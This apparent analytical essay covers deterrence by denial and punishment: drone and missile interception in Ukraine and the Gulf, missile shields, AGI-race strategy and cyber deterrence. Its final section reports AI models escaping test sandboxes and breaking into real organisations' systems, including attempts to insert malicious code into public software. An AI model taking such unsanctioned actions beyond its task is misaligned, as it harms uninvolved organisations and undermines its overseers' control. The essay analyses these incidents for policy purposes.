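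AI cuts development costs most where ideas are cheap to test. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), three researchers linked to the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, estimate in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* that AI agents could generate and test a thousand new code-breaking algorithms for a few hundred dollars, while a human team might spend a million dollars on one promising idea. Interceptors still need flight tests, so AI is likely to save less on them. The attacker may also have AI, and if missiles and interceptors get cheaper at the same rate, the cost ratio between them stays at ten to one.

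Because interceptors sometimes miss, the relevant figure is the cost per kill, which is the price of a shot divided by its chance of success. A $100,000 interceptor that hits one time in four costs $400,000 per kill. A defence can be worth paying for even when it costs more than the weapon it stops. Spending $10 million to stop a $1 million missile makes sense if it saves a $100 million power station. The ratio between the two sides' costs helps show how long the defender can keep paying for interceptions, and therefore whether an attacker can hope to outlast it.

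### Drones against drones in Ukraine

Ukraine has achieved a favourable cost ratio without relying on AI to redesign its defences. Russia attacks its cities with Shaheds, which are Iranian-designed propeller drones. Kelly Grieco of the Stimson Center estimates in Middle East Eye that each one costs $20,000 to $50,000. Ukraine's interceptor drones, which grew out of small racing-style aircraft, cost $1,000 to $2,000 each, according to Defence24's *Race for the skies*. Even if Ukraine needed five $2,000 interceptors to destroy each Shahed, it would spend $10,000 to stop a drone that costs at least $20,000.

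Interception rates improved as these drones arrived in numbers. The rate rose from 80.2 per cent in December 2025 to 90 per cent in March 2026, according to *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine's interception rate climbs to 90%* (Kossov, 2026). This halved the share of weapons that got through, so Russia would have had to launch about twice as many to do the same damage. On 24 March, Ukraine stopped 94.6 per cent of nearly 1,000 drones, though some 50 still got through, according to *Drone-on-drone War* (Molloy, 2026), which credits interceptor drones with one in three of all Russian aerial targets destroyed. The rates come from the Ukrainian defence ministry (Ruitenberg, 2026, *Ukraine claims near-90% air-defense success in March as attacks increase*), which has reasons to publish flattering figures during a war.

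Counts of kills by interceptor drones vary much more. Defence24 gives over 33,000 for March alone, whereas *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) gives more than 3,500 by May. Russia launched about 41,500 Shaheds in the first seven months of 2026, or roughly 6,000 a month, so if the larger figure is right, most of those kills must be of smaller battlefield drones.

Russia responded with jet-powered drones that fly at over 400 km/h, with some reaching 650 km/h. Harasym and colleagues count about 350 launched in June and 1,500 in July, and the share of all drones that Ukraine intercepted began to fall. Defence24 estimates that by August Russia was building around 3,000 jet-powered drones a month and interceptor drones were stopping only about 10 per cent of them.

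Ukraine's defences as a whole did better, because they include aircraft, missiles and jamming. They were stopping 55 per cent of jet drones by late September, according to Zoria (2026) in *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%*, and the air force soon afterwards reported a record 84 per cent (NV's *Ukrainian air defenses down record 84% of Russian jet Shahed drones* (2026)). But the cost per kill now ranged from $2,000 with an interceptor drone to $4 million, according to Mukhina (2026) in *Ukraine's top war charity names only way to save*. Serhiy Rakhmanin, a member of Ukraine's parliamentary defence committee, said that engineers could design interceptors to match the jets but that mass-producing them cheaply was a major hurdle (NV's *Mass-producing affordable drone interceptors is Ukraine's next major hurdle* (2026)).

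So a very favourable cost-exchange ratio lasted for months rather than years, and it didn't persuade Russia to stop. According to Volodymyr Zelensky, whom Zoria cites, Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet drones and similar weapons in 2027. A war already under way is a poor test of deterrence, since the attacker has already decided to fight, but it does show that a determined opponent responds to denial by looking for a weapon that the defence can't yet handle.

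### Remote control and autonomy

Pilots, rather than AI, probably deserve most of the credit for Ukraine's success with interceptor drones. Under ordinary remote control, a pilot uses a video feed to steer the interceptor into its target, while autonomous guidance lets software do some or all of that work. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes AI that handles single functions, such as recognising a target or navigating the last stretch. Such systems typically do not find, select and attack targets on their own.

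Богапов (2026) reports in *ШI-перехоплення* that a more ambitious interceptor passed its first combat trials over the Kharkiv region in June 2026. A developer in Brave1, Ukraine's state cluster for defence technology, had automated 95 per cent of the interception process. The operator selects the target and authorises the attack, and the drone computes a course, recognises the target and steers into it. This was one system in early trials, although Defence24 describes it as though Ukrainian forces in general now worked that way. The 95 per cent figure is the share of the process that is automated, not a success rate. The trials also came after March, so this system can't explain the improvement over the winter. A simpler explanation is that interceptor drones flew more often. Harasym and colleagues report that they flew nearly 55 per cent more sorties in March than in February.

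Lange, an analyst who tests such systems for weaknesses, wrote late in 2026 that most demonstrations of interceptor drones include few or no actual takedowns, that commercial AI guidance tends to make mistakes or malfunction, and that this is why Ukraine employs thousands of interceptor pilots. He offers no data, but the need for so many pilots suggests that autonomous interception is not yet reliable.

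Autonomy would still be valuable if it worked. Jamming causes most interceptor losses, according to Defence24, and a drone that can complete an interception on its own is much less exposed to it. A single operator could also engage several attackers at once, which matters when hundreds arrive in a night.

Attackers get the same benefits. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* concludes that Russia has probably fielded a fully autonomous attack drone, the V2U. Ukrainian technicians who took apart captured V2Us found no equipment for an operator to steer them, but enough computing power to run AI that perceives and decides. Defenders cannot stop such a drone by cutting its control link, which is one of the cheapest defences against other drones.

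### Missiles and empty magazines in the Gulf

The 2026 war with Iran gave a less favourable result. By 1 March, the second day, Iran had fired 165 ballistic missiles, 2 cruise missiles and 541 drones at the United Arab Emirates (UAE), which shot down more than 92 per cent of them. Outside the Beltway's *The Logistics of Massive Air Defense* itemises the estimated costs, and its total for Iran matches Grieco's.

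| | Fired | Shot down | Cost to Iran | Cost to the UAE | UAE spending per Iranian dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ballistic missiles | 165 | 152 | $165–330m | $1.2–1.5bn | about $4–9 |
| Drones | 541 | 506 | $11–27m | $253–759m | about $9–70 |

The missile row assumes two Patriot interceptors per kill at $4 million to $5 million each. The drone row's assumption of $500,000 to $1.5 million per kill is less certain. CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* notes that the defenders generally kept Patriots for missiles, although popular accounts compare a $20,000 drone with a $4 million Patriot. IBTimes UK's *$20K Drones Vs. $4M Patriot Missiles* mentions fighter jets firing guided rockets at $20,000 to $30,000 a shot. At one rocket per kill, stopping the 506 drones would have cost $10 million to $15 million, excluding the cost of the flights. That is about what Iran paid for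 the drones. Using two Ukrainian interceptor drones per kill would have cost about $2 million.

A defender with the right equipment can stop drones for less than they cost the attacker. This is much harder with ballistic missiles, though the comparison depends on prices that nobody outside Iran knows well. *Burn Rate*, from the Washington think tank JINSA, estimates that in the June 2025 war Iran's missiles cost $1.1 billion to $6.6 billion and the American and Israeli interceptors cost $1.48 billion to $1.58 billion. The defenders therefore spent between 22 cents and $1.44 on interceptors for every dollar Iran spent on missiles.

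The supply of interceptors was a tighter limit than money. At two shots per kill, the UAE fired 304 Patriots in two days, about half of the roughly 600 that Lockheed Martin built in all of 2025. By late July, the American Patriot stockpile had fallen by about 65 per cent (ABC News' *US stockpile of Patriot interceptors diminished by some 65%, think tank estimates* (2026)). CSIS's *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories* estimates that fewer than 1,000 Patriots and about 250 longer-range THAAD interceptors remained. According to a JINSA report covered by Fox News, Bahrain may have used up to 87 per cent of its Patriots, and Israel was letting some cluster munitions through to save its best interceptors.

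An opponent can also estimate when a defence will run out of interceptors. If the defence stops 92 per cent of an attack today but will run out next week, the attacker has a reason to keep firing cheap weapons until the interceptors are gone. AI might help by speeding up design and production, but interceptors due in 2029 would do little to deter an attack in 2027.

### Denying an invasion of Taiwan

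Denial works better against an invasion than against a bombardment. To take Taiwan, China would have to move an army across a strait about 130 km wide at its narrowest, in ships that are slow, expensive and limited in number. If enough of them sink, the invasion fails, no matter how many missiles have hit the island.

Admiral Samuel Paparo, head of the US Indo-Pacific Command, told the Washington Post in June 2024 that he wanted to turn the Taiwan Strait into an "unmanned hellscape". Masses of drones in the air, on the water and beneath it would delay a Chinese fleet for about a month while heavier American forces arrived. The main programme to supply them was Replicator, which the Pentagon announced in August 2023 to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. It had delivered hundreds by the deadline, and the Pentagon then moved the work to a new group under its Special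 Operations Command. In November 2025 Taiwan's president, Lai Ching-te, proposed about $40 billion in extra defence spending over eight years, including an air defence network called T-Dome and large numbers of drones, but he needed approval from a legislature that opposition parties control.

Ukraine's experience gives some support to the idea. With hardly any navy, it used missiles and explosive drone boats to drive Russia's fleet out of the western Black Sea. But Ukraine can bring in parts by land and revise its designs every few weeks. Taiwan is an island that China could blockade, so it would largely fight with what it had on the first day. Russia's quick switch to jets suggests that a drone stockpile could be out of date before anyone uses it. Taiwan needs a large stock, factories that can keep changing the design, and components that don't come from China, which has the world's largest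 drone industry.

Drones that sink landing craft also do little against a blockade or a slow campaign of pressure. If China became convinced that an invasion would fail, it could still turn to either of these, as in Schelling's salami tactics.

### When a shield looks like preparation for attack

Between nuclear rivals, defending successfully can make war more likely. Suppose country B has 400 nuclear warheads and country A builds a shield that can stop 40. If B attacks first, 360 warheads arrive and the shield has hardly helped. If A attacks first and destroys 90 per cent of B's arsenal, B has 40 warheads left to retaliate with, and the shield might stop them all. A shield far too small to protect A from an attack could therefore protect it from revenge. As Pimpale puts it, the stronger a state's missile defence is, the less thorough its first strike has to be. (The rest of what a disarming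 strike would take is a separate matter.)

A may not intend to strike first, but B can't verify that and has to plan for what A could do. B can build more warheads, which has so far cost less than building the defences to stop them, or it can prepare to launch sooner after a warning. A's shield lowers S if B believes it could help A strike first.

The United States and the Soviet Union accepted this reasoning in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. It limited each country to two defended sites with up to 100 interceptors each, one around the capital and one around a field of missile silos. Protecting leaders or silos makes retaliation more certain and so strengthens deterrence, while protecting a whole country threatens the other side's deterrent. The treaty also banned space-based interceptors, and a 1974 protocol reduced the two sites to one. The United States left the treaty in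 2002, saying it needed defences against states such as North Korea and Iran. In 2018 Vladimir Putin presented a nuclear-powered cruise missile and other new weapons as Russia's answer to American missile defence.

Golden Dome, the missile shield that Donald Trump ordered in January 2025, was supposed to stop every kind of missile from every adversary, including Russia and China. The plan has since narrowed, and General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, said in September 2026 that the priority was to stop an attack by a rogue state or a "coercive decapitation", meaning a surprise strike on the country's leaders, according to Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). The first stage, due by 2028, would connect existing systems, and the second, due by 2035, would add newer technology such as directed-energy weapons.

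Guetlein puts the cost of Golden Dome at $185 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office estimates $1.2 trillion over twenty years for a system that fully carried out Trump's order, which is about three times as much per year. The two estimates are for different systems, and the Pentagon has refused to brief the budget office on the one it plans to build.

Space-based interceptors are the most contentious part of Golden Dome. They don't exist yet, and *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit* (Scoles, 2026) describes companies competing to build them. Twelve contractors had passed ground tests by August 2026, and flight tests begin in 2027. *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* (Lamb and Grego, 2026) rejects the whole scheme.

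Basing interceptors in orbit makes the cost-exchange ratio worse. Interceptors in low orbit circle the Earth constantly, so only a small share are within reach of any one launch site at a given moment. If that share were one in a hundred, each extra missile in a salvo would require a hundred extra interceptors in orbit. At Pimpale's hoped-for price of $100,000 each, these would cost $10 million, which brings back the ten-to-one ratio he expects AI to remove.

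Funding is also in doubt. Congress provided $24 billion for missile defence in July 2025, including $5.6 billion for space-based interceptors. Trump asked for another $18 billion for Golden Dome in 2027 through a special budget bill, but John Thune, the Senate majority leader, indicated in September that the bill was unlikely to pass. The programme's head has warned that it would likely end without the additional money (Aviation Week, *Golden Dome Faces Budget Uncertainty Amid Growth*, 2026).

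The narrower goal of preventing decapitation should worry rivals less than Trump's original one. Such a defence is close to what the ABM Treaty allowed around capitals, and like Perimeter, it reduces the pressure to launch on a doubtful warning. But a thin shield is best suited to intercepting the few missiles a country might have left after a first strike, and Russia and China have to plan for what the 2035 stage might become. They may well build more warheads to counter a system that never works, much as the United States armed against a missile gap that did not exist.

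### Riding out the race to AGI

Denial through resilience has also been proposed for the AI race. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), written for the research institute RAND, starts from the expectation that the first state to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. A rival that believes this has reason to race recklessly, or to attack before it is too late. Frelinger and Mueller look to the Cold War, when nuclear forces that could ride out an attack steadied the rivalry because they did not have to fire at the first alarm.

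Under Rideout, the United States would make its AI ecosystem resilient enough that sabotage or a military strike could not cripple it. It would also develop ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons quickly, so that no rival could expect to win a war through a sudden breakthrough. The strategy is meant to deter both attacks on AI development and attacks that use new AI-enabled weapons, rather than to win the AI race or slow it down.

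*Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an anonymous blog's assessment, describes the measures in more detail. They include hardening, dispersing and duplicating infrastructure, and protecting key people. A new Strategic AI Response Agency would develop countermeasures, and a National Intelligence Center for AI would watch for dangerous military applications abroad. Rideout also rejects MAIM's readiness to attack a rival's AI infrastructure, arguing that such attacks could themselves set off a catastrophe.

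In the inequality, resilience lowers p for a saboteur, and good countermeasures lower G, the prize for getting ahead. G may not have to fall far. With the first section's numbers, an attack stops being worthwhile once G drops from 100 to about 83.

The anonymous assessment challenges most of the strategy's assumptions. The most important assumption is that an AI lead turns into military power slowly enough for others to respond. If AI began to improve itself very fast, holding out through the transition might only postpone defeat. Speed could be a problem even without such rapid self-improvement, because AI may find weaknesses in submarines and warheads much faster than states can build or modify them. Construction of the first Columbia-class missile submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade. Generous and colleagues, who raise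 this problem, propose keeping a wide variety of ways to retaliate and continuing to invent new ones, which they admit could start an arms race.

Rideout also assumes that American intelligence can spot a dangerous application in time, even though the paper doubts that states can tell when a rival is close to AGI. The anonymous assessment calls this a contradiction. The contradiction is less serious for weapons that need factories and test flights, which satellites can see, than for cyber weapons, which need neither.

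The strategy also assumes that resilience is fairly cheap and that private companies will cooperate, though spare data centres cost money and dispersed ones may be less efficient. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), a separate study, proposes data centres with strict internal partitions and one-way data links, and judges that they could be built now with proven technology. These would protect AI models from theft and tampering, but not from bombing.

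The hardest assumption to test is that China would see all this as defensive. A hardened AI programme resembles a missile shield, because it takes away the rival's means of stopping a bid for dominance. If China thinks sabotage is its last safeguard, American hardening could persuade it to act before the work is finished. In another RAND essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurance. That seems safer, because a country that can absorb an attack gives its rival less to fear if it has also promised not to exploit its lead and the rival believes the promise.

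### Whether the attacker believes it

Critics object that denial deters only if the opponent sees the defence and believes it will work. Ukraine was able to defend Kyiv in February 2022, but Russia's leaders expected the city to fall within days, so Ukraine's defences did not deter them from invading. AI makes it harder to show an opponent how strong a defence is, because much of the improvement is in software, which is difficult to observe from outside.

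A defender can respond by demonstrating its defence through tests, exercises and exports. Combat is the most convincing demonstration, and the Chinese armed forces can study every published interception rate from Ukraine and the Gulf. Staged demonstrations are less convincing, especially if Lange is right that few of them include a kill. Demonstrating a defence also helps the enemy to defeat it, so a defender is better off publishing results while keeping its methods secret. For example, it can announce how many drones it shot down without revealing how its interceptors recognise them.

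Defenders of denial also point out that it is useful even when it fails to deter. An interceptor can shoot down missiles even if the attacker doubted it would work, whereas retaliation cannot bring back what the attacker destroyed. This is Snyder's distinction between deterrence and defence. Denial's defensive value is a good reason to spend money on it, but doesn't answer the objection, because the war has still happened.

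Another reply is that doubt may be enough to deter an attack. In the first section's example, the attacker gives up once its estimate of p falls from 0.6 to 0.5, so the defender only has to convince it that the odds of success are even. This probably works on a cautious government that is able to wait. An overconfident leader will see the same uncertainty as a reason for hope, and a desperate one may accept the risk.

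How effective a defence must seem in order to deter an attacker also depends on what the attacker wants. On 24 March Russia could see that about 95 per cent of its drones had failed, but it kept launching them because even 50 drones can damage a power grid and exhaust a city. An invasion fleet that lost 95 per cent of its ships would achieve nothing. Denial is therefore far more likely to deter an opponent that needs to take and hold territory than one that only needs to do damage.

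## Punishment and denial in cyberspace

Cyber operations disrupt or damage other people's computers, or steal information from them. They fit poorly into deterrence theory long before AI agents could carry them out, and AI has worsened some of these difficulties and eased others.

### Why cyberattacks were hard to deter before AI

A state can punish an attack only if it knows who did it. Attribution, which means identifying the attacker confidently enough to act, tends to be slow because attackers work through other people's machines and can imitate one another's tools. In June 2017 the NotPetya malware spread from Ukraine and did roughly $10 billion of damage worldwide, but the American and British governments did not publicly blame the Russian military until February 2018. Investigators often know more than they can publish, because the evidence would reveal how they got it. When the FBI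 blamed North Korea for the 2014 hack of Sony Pictures, many independent experts were unconvinced. An attacker who expects such doubt will estimate q, the chance of punishment, to be fairly low.

Cyber capabilities are also hard to advertise. Opponents can't check a government's claim that it has excellent hackers. A state can display a missile and still use it later, but many cyber weapons depend on a flaw that the target doesn't know about, and demonstrating one may prompt the target to repair the flaw. Once researchers had analysed Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian centrifuges, software makers could fix the flaws it relied on.

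Most cyber operations are too small to justify serious retaliation. Suppose an attacker gains 1 from each successful intrusion, succeeds 90 per cent of the time, and gains nothing by holding back. If the victim punishes one intrusion in ten, inflicting a loss of 5 each time, the expected value of an intrusion is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, so the attacker keeps going. A punishment of 10 would deter the attacker, but few governments will impose heavy sanctions over one stolen file. Attackers can therefore use what Schelling called salami tactics, causing a serious loss through a thousand small thefts.

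Many attackers aren't states. In May 2021 criminals forced Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel for the American East Coast, to shut down for several days. A criminal gang has no power stations that a state could threaten in retaliation, and a government that shelters the gang can deny any connection to it.

### Nye's four routes and persistent engagement

Joseph Nye, an American political scientist, thought that Cold War images of massive retaliation had misled people about cyberspace. In *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017), he described four ways to discourage an attack: punishment, denial, entanglement and norms.

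A government can punish a cyberattack with sanctions, criminal charges or bombs, as well as with a cyberattack of its own. Denial has the advantage that the defender doesn't need to identify the attacker, because a well-protected network keeps out spies and thieves alike. Entanglement deters attacks because the two sides depend on each other, so an attack would hurt the attacker too. China, for instance, would lose exports and investments if it crippled the American economy. Norms deter attacks because violating them damages the attacker's reputation. In 2015 a group of governments at the United Nations, including the United States, Russia and China, endorsed a norm against damaging critical infrastructure in peacetime.

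In the inequality, entanglement lowers G, the gain from a successful attack, and norms add a reputational penalty even if nobody retaliates. Neither has much effect on a country like North Korea, which trades little and already has a poor reputation. Nye compared cyberattacks to crime, which governments deter imperfectly, and thought the useful question was whom a state could deter from doing what.

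Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett rejected this approach in *Deterrence Is Not a Credible Strategy for Cyberspace* (2017). Deterrence succeeds when the opponent does nothing, but they argued that opponents in an interconnected network are in constant contact, can act with little effort and can always find another weakness. In their view, a state that waits for an attack gives up the initiative. It should operate continuously, finding opponents in its networks, exposing their tools and disrupting operations still in preparation. US Cyber Command adopted this strategy in 2018 under the name persistent engagement. Around that year's midterm elections, it reportedly cut off the internet connection of a Russian company that spread political propaganda.

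In Snyder's terms, persistent engagement is mostly defence, because it reduces what opponents can do rather than changing their intentions. Critics feared that constant operations in foreign networks would cause escalation. This hasn't obviously happened so far, which Fischerkeller and Harknett explain by arguing that rivals tacitly keep their operations below the level of an armed attack. It is harder to say whether the strategy works. In February 2024 American agencies reported that Chinese state hackers had kept access to some critical infrastructure networks for at least five years, nearly as long as Cyber Command had been practising persistent engagement.

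The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Fischerkeller and Harknett accept that deterrence has worked against cyberattacks as destructive as armed force, and Nye did not expect it to stop everyday espionage. Both views fit Lonergan's observation that great powers have deterred specific cyberattacks better than malicious activity in general.

The evidence for that observation is suggestive. Russian hackers cut power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers in December 2015 and attacked Kyiv's grid a year later. They have also broken into American energy companies but have never turned off the power there. This may be because the United States can punish Russia far more severely than Ukraine could at the time, but the hackers may instead be saving their access for a war.

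A second case is weaker. In September 2015, after the United States had threatened sanctions, Xi Jinping and Barack Obama agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets to help its companies. The security firm FireEye later recorded a marked fall in Chinese intrusions, but it had begun in 2014, and by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement.

Lonergan's observation is probably right, partly because a quiet theft may go unnoticed for years, while a blackout is impossible to miss and does enough harm to justify a large investigation and a severe response.

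### What AI agents can do

AI agents affect denial most directly, because they may let attackers succeed more often and at lower cost. The best evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading AI models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the institute's hardest simulated network so far, Zero Energy, which imitates that of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research.

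*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months building the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. AISI had planted a weak route for models to find in earlier tests, but it did not plant one this time. It then set three OpenAI models to work on the network without human help.

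| Model | Successes | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve successes in a row could come from a true success rate as low as about 78 per cent, but the improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol is far too large to be luck.

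Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes the test's limits. AISI switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse or limit such work. A setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, roughly that of an attacker with a foothold but no login credentials. The network had automated security controls but no staff watching for intruders, so the test can't show whether a model would avoid detection or do lasting damage in a real company. Zero Energy was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, which gave the models less to search but also fewer ways in.

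AISI nevertheless calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models can probably do more than results from one network can show. It also thinks the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical" for cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can reach that threshold by planning and carrying out a novel attack on a hardened target, given only a high-level goal.

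A well-defended network would lower the success rate, but an attack this cheap can fail many times and still be worthwhile. If an agent gained a foothold in one company in ten, and defenders then caught it nine times out of ten, it would need about 100 attempts for each success. At $168 an attempt, that comes to $16,800, which many criminal gangs could afford. Each failure can also alert somebody, which may be a bigger problem for the attacker than the expense.

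These abilities are also improving quickly. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an easier AISI network, which did contain a planted route, though it succeeded in only 3 of 10 attempts. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that the length of the cyber tasks models can reliably complete was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months. The length would grow nearly threefold a year at the first rate and nearly sixfold at the second. Newer models have since exceeded both trends.

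### Finding flaws, repairing them and spreading the skill

Defenders can use the same skill. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, measured how well models find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63 per cent of the easy challenges and 39 per cent of the hard ones, compared with 14 and 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved a challenge in the top "elite" category. GPT-6 Astra did worse on the medium challenges (30 per cent) than on the hard ones, so the labels are only a rough guide to difficulty. A software maker that finds such flaws before an attacker can exploit them can remove them for everyone.

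AISI tried this on its own systems in a two-week exercise, using several leading models to search a copy of its research platform. Its staff found and fixed several real problems, including one that would have let an intruder impersonate other users. Large software makers are doing similar work on a much bigger scale. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said in November 2026 that major companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in a month. These counts indicate how active defenders are, but they don't measure how many flaws remain.

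Hacking capability is also spreading through open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In mid-2026 AISI found that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber performance of closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The lag had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The Decoder reported that one AISI test cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

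If that lag holds, open-weight models will match GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, between March and June 2027. AISI warns that its finding doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the most recent jumps. If they do, the lack of safeguards that made the Zero Energy test look artificial will become ordinary, because people can remove the safeguards from models they run on their own computers. Developers can't monitor how those models are used or take them back. More of the world's capable attackers would then have little to lose from sanctions, which would weaken deterrence by punishment even if attribution didn't get harder.

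### Whether attack or defence gains

The argument that AI favours attackers in the short run is based on how organisations work. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argues that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). He starts from security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that offensive problems are technical and defensive ones political. An attacker's agent can try things and fail without serious consequences. A hospital that lets an agent change its network risks shutting down its own equipment, and someone has to approve the change first.

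Suppose a company takes 30 days to install a patch after a software flaw becomes public, and attackers need 20 days to work out how to exploit the flaw. The company is exposed for 10 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to 1 day and the company is no faster, it is exposed for 29 days, even though AI may also have helped the software maker find the flaw and write the patch. If the company then cuts its installation time to 2 days, it is exposed for only 1 day, compared with 10 before AI.

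In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI could transform cyber operations within months. Software makers then issued repairs at record rates, but by late September observers had seen no comparable rise in attacks. On 24 November, however, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, which it linked partly to cheap open models (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). None of the exploited weaknesses were new, so organisations with good basic security probably avoided many of these attacks. This is consistent with the NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), which expects AI to change the speed and scale of attacks more than the goals behind them.

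Defenders have some advantages over the long run. They own the source code and can search it before they release it, and once they repair a flaw, no future attacker can use it. OpenAI also gives approved security users a less restricted version of GPT-6.2 Astra than the public one, so some defenders get the strongest tools before most attackers do. If software contains a limited number of serious flaws, enough searching should eventually make new ones rare and expensive to find.

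The supply of flaws may not shrink, however. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Security Priorities* that AI-generated code may add weaknesses faster than people can review and repair them. Old industrial equipment often can't be updated at all, and better code doesn't stop an employee from being tricked into giving away a password. Defence could therefore succeed at companies that write and run software well while still failing at small utilities and hospitals, where a breach can hurt the public.

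Attackers will probably gain overall for the next year or two, because AI models are improving faster than organisations change their habits. The long-run outcome is much less certain and depends more on how quickly defenders install patches than on which side has the better model. A state that relies on denial would benefit from helping its weakest organisations patch faster, because attackers can choose their targets.

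### Attribution when agents do the work

Investigators often recognise a group of hackers by its habits and favourite tools. If dozens of groups use the same freely available agents, those habits become less distinctive, and a state could hide among criminals more easily. A government could also face several more attacks before it had worked out who was behind the first. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15 hours to get through Zero Energy, while the public attribution of NotPetya took nearly eight months.

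AI can also make attribution easier. A company that runs a model on its own servers keeps records of what users ask it to do. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that it had caught a group using Claude to attack about 30 organisations, and it judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The hackers' instructions to Claude gave Anthropic better evidence than most victims get. Sophisticated attackers will presumably move to open-weight models on their own machines, where no outside company keeps records. AI may therefore make it easier to identify careless attackers but harder to identify careful states, which are the main targets of deterrent threats.

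### Intrusions that nobody ordered

In 2026 investigators also began to find attacks with no human attacker behind them. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Anthropic then checked about 141,000 records of its own cybersecurity tests, and on 30 July its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. Two of the three had not noticed, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests*. Models from Google and Meta also reached real systems during tests that summer.

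Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September, added a fourth case from January. It had gone undiscovered until August because the first search missed the relevant records. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. In all four cases, the people running the test had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet.

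Misunderstanding can't explain everything, though, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames not only poor operational security but also the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In a separate AISI test that deliberately allowed internet access, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case it tried to get malicious code into public software, though AISI (2026) found that no real-world harm resulted. Better models won't necessarily behave better, as AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra attempted such attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models, although the experiment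 was entirely simulated.

Neither the companies nor any government had ordered these intrusions. If one of the victims had been a Chinese power company, its engineers would have seen a skilled intrusion from an American AI company, and China might reasonably have suspected the US government. The proof that nobody intended the intrusion would have been in the AI company's private records, which China would have had little reason to trust.

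A threat to retaliate can't deter an attack like this in the usual way, because nobody compares the gains and costs of attacking. A model in the middle of a task isn't concerned about sanctions on the country it came from. But people did decide how carefully to run the tests, and a threat can influence that decision. Say a precaution costs k and reduces the chance of an accidental intrusion from r₀ to r₁. A developer that cares only about punishment will take the precaution if

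(r₀ − r₁)qC > k.

If a precaution cuts the risk from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, the punishment costs 100 and the chance of punishment is 0.5, the developer will spend up to 0.04 × 0.5 × 100 = 2 on the precaution. If only one victim in three notices the intrusion and nobody else reports it, the chance of punishment cannot exceed about 0.33, and the developer will spend at most about 1.3. Using punishment to encourage precautions is closer to negligence law than to nuclear deterrence, and fines or lawsuits suit this purpose much better than a counterattack.

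The formula also shows how punishment could backfire. Most of these cases became public because the developers looked for them and published what they found. If a developer expects severe punishment for anything it discloses, it has a good reason not to look. Governments could avoid this by being lenient with developers that report an intrusion quickly and harsh with those that hide one.

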